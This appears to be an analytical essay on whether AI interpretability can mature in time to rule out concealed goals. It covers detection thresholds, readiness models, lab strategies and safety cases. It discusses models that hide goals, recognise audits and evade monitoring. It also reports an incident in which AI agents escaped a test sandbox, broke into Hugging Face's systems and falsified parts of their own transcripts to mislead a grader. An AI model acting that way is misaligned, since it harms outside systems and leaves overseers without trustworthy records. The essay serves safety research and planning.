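If a tool's detection rate for concealed goals rises from 15% to 60%, it finds four times as many of them but only halves the risk that one remains after a clean result. Getting that risk below one in 1,000 would require a detection rate above 99%. Researchers would also have to know the rate, which they can measure only on goals that somebody planted. A goal that arose on its own, in a model that recognises audits, could be harder to find.

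*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an ARC plan that depends on passing such a threshold. Researchers would watch a model during training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to improve a method for estimating the model's behaviour, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model so that this estimate falls.

If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, testers need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. ARC hopes to calculate the probability of failure from the algorithm the model has learned, without having to observe any failures. But an estimate that could be off by one in 10,000 is no help with a risk of one in ten million, and training a model against a poor estimate might lower the estimate without lowering the risk. ARC has not yet estimated even the ordinary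 error rate of a trained network with 432 parameters well enough to meet its own standard.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described both kinds of use, comparing interpretability to opening a watch that is ticking normally to see whether it will break down next month. A repairer who finds a worn gear has learned something useful straight away. But the repairer would have to inspect every part that could stop the watch before promising that it will keep running.

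### The chance of being ready in time

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the pattern of progress affects the uses that need a threshold. Suppose a developer will need something close to a full account of its models in five years. The account depends on a key step, which arrives at a constant average rate of 15% a year, and filling in the rest then takes three years. The key step therefore has to arrive within the first two years:

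chance of being ready = 1 − exp(−0.15 × (5 − 3)) ≈ 26%

If filling in the details takes one year, the key step can come at any time in the first four years, and the chance rises to about 45%. If filling in the details takes five years, roughly as long as biologists needed to work out the codon table, the chance is zero.

The key step has about a 53% chance of arriving within the five years. If filling in the rest of the explanation then takes three years, there is a 27% chance that the step arrives but the explanation is unfinished when the developer needs it. This may be the most dangerous outcome, because people would know that a real breakthrough had happened and would be tempted to rely on the explanation too early.

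The developer could raise the chance from 26% to 45% by shortening the filling-in by two years, postponing the need by two years, or doubling the rate at which the key step arrives. Nobody knows how to double the arrival rate of an unknown idea, but people can do some of the preparation for filling-in without knowing what the idea will be.

The calculation also gives a date for changing the plan. A key step that arrives after the second year cannot help by the fifth, so if it has not arrived by the end of the second year, the developer should stop counting on it, even if the research looks promising.

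Suppose instead that progress is steady. Researchers can explain 10% of a model's behaviour today, and the share rises by 10 points a year. In five years they can explain 60%, six times the starting share and a great help in finding faults. But a use that requires 90% won't be possible for eight years. Postponing that use from year five to year seven would raise coverage only to 80%. The developer would still not be ready, even though the same delay nearly doubled the chance of success in the sudden case. The extra coverage would help with other work.

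These results depend heavily on the arrival rate, which nobody knows. At 1% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette estimated for mathematical conjectures, the developer's chance of being ready is 2%. At seventy times that rate, roughly how much AI has recently sped up the solution of famous problems, the chance is 75%. Progress could also combine both patterns, with readouts improving every year while a full account depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

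### How three groups have chosen

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a new approach in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues said they changed direction partly because they were disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, including their own, and partly because newer models behave in ways that are more relevant to safety, so researchers can study the problems directly. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon.

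The team chooses a goal that would help advanced AI go well and a task that measures progress towards it, then starts with the simplest methods. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, they look for a task that tests what they think they have learned. The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by how well it helps with such tasks.

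This approach suits steady progress because partial improvements show up in the results on each task. Its main risk, as the team acknowledges, is that a method can fit the task without solving the real problem. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly decides to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss more careful deception. The approach may also undervalue work that becomes useful only past a threshold. A method that explains 60% of a model in great detail could perform worse than a simple probe on every current task and still be the only way to reach 99%.

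Gao, at OpenAI, replied the same month and argued for continuing to seek full understanding, which he presented as personal opinion. He compares ordinary tests of a model to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. With a real debugger, the programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. A safety method could fail on those models without warning if nobody understands why it works, but someone who does understand may be able to predict which changes would break it.

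Gao does not expect the present methods to work directly on the largest models. He plans to make something like GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, fully interpretable, and then use what researchers learn to do the same for GPT-2. One supporter, commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, says that research should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If those results are needed in five years, a ten-year programme will finish in time only if AI makes it at least twice as fast. Gao's plan therefore looks much better to someone who expects automated research to work well, or who thinks dangerous systems are further away.

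The same commenter's stronger argument is that understanding the cause of a problem would let developers correct it directly, instead of selecting models whose problems a tool misses. Even a commenter who doubts that full understanding is possible wants some groups to keep working towards it, partly because the results seem more likely to apply to very different systems.

Anthropic's team shifted towards work with nearer-term results during 2026. On 3 December, Lindsey attributed the shift mostly to demand for such work. The company needs help with unwanted behaviour in models it already uses, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning is also getting harder to monitor, and Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team still does some basic research on how models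 think and how training generalises.

Work that starts in December 2026 and takes 6 to 18 months to produce useful results will be ready between June 2027 and June 2028. That is slightly later than the earliest date on which Anthropic thinks its systems might automate top research teams, so a more ambitious programme would be even less likely to be ready by then.

Each team's choice is reasonable given its own aims and expectations, but together these choices determine how many researchers work on each approach. One reader of Gao's post was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were following complementary approaches. Since then, Anthropic has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. If a full account turns out to be necessary, fewer people in the largest groups will be working on it than two years ago. Governments and charities that fund research could correct for this by supporting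 work that companies have good reasons not to do.

### Planning for gradual, sudden and late arrival

If progress is gradual, planners should mostly fund tools that developers can use now and tests that compare these tools with simpler ones. People may slowly come to trust a tool for more than it can do. For example, after three years of rising detection rates, they may treat a clean result as proof that a model has no problem. Developers can guard against this by writing down in advance what detection rate they require for each decision, and on what kind of planted problem.

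If progress depends on a sudden breakthrough, a planner would want to fund several different approaches, because nobody knows which will succeed. The planner would also want money and computing power that researchers can redirect quickly, since each year saved on follow-up work means the breakthrough could come a year later and still be in time. Spending most of the budget on one large programme that can't change course would be wasteful.

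If understanding comes late, the most valuable work is on safeguards for models whose internals nobody understands. A small long-term research programme would still make sense, because an account that arrives in ten years could help with models built after the deadline. Slowing capabilities development helps most if understanding is only slightly late. In the steady example, the researchers needed three more years, so a two-year delay would have given them better tools but not a full account.

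Planners can't be sure which of these will happen, so it is best to start with preparations that would help in all of them.

### Checks, people and access

Tests of new methods take a long time to build. To test whether a method detects concealed goals, researchers need many models with known goals, planted in different ways and at different stages of training. They should keep some of these models secret from anyone developing the method, as CASP did with protein structures. If they built this collection only after a claimed breakthrough, the work would add to the three years of filling-in. Anthropic's admission that it had run fewer tests of this kind than planned suggests that even a well-funded company can easily put them off.

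Trained people are scarce. *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on explaining networks from their parts. If filling in the details after a key step took 600 person-years, they would need three to six years, even if they all switched to it immediately. AI agents may do most of this work, but people will still have to judge whether the explanations are right. Pragmatic research helps by training people to work with activations and test hypotheses about models. Those skills would also be useful if a breakthrough came from other research.

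The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows why developers should arrange access for investigators before an incident occurs. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

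The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter them because they expected an automatic grader to read them. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91 pages or in OpenAI's own report. Better interpretability tools would have made little difference to investigators who could not run the model.

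Preventing this problem takes fairly few resources. Developers do not have to store all of a model's activations, because researchers can recompute them months later from the model's weights and an exact record of the text it processed. Developers do need to keep the model in working order, protect the record from the model, and agree in advance who may examine both. They should also keep copies from earlier in training, since comparing neurons before and after a change helped auditors find planted behaviour. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do this. These evaluators could practise on harmless cases before investigating a serious one.

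### Assurances that need other support

A safety case should not depend on interpretability to show that a model has no concealed goal until the tools meet the threshold needed to show this. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei similarly recommends pursuing safety in general through several independent methods, including interpretability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised this way. It argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone knowing. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment that draws partly on interpretability. Other parts of the case address what would happen if this conclusion were wrong: limits on what the models could do covertly, monitoring of their use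 inside the company, restricted environments, automatic blocks on some actions, and reviews of code changes. Most of these precautions can work even if nobody understands the model's activations.

The parts of Anthropic's case are not fully independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the good record of earlier models and the latest assessment could be misleading. The company also describes its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has unknown misalignment of this kind. A second behavioural test would do little about this shared weakness, so a restriction that holds whatever the model intends would help more.

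Such restrictions may not be enough for some decisions. A developer that lets a model train its successors with little supervision is trusting the model's goals, because people may be unable to check everything it does. If interpretability can't yet rule out a concealed goal, the developer can keep people in charge of that work and accept slower progress, or take the risk. Competition will make the slower option harder to choose as the decision approaches, so developers should decide early what evidence they would need before handing over the work, and let outside evaluators judge whether they have it.
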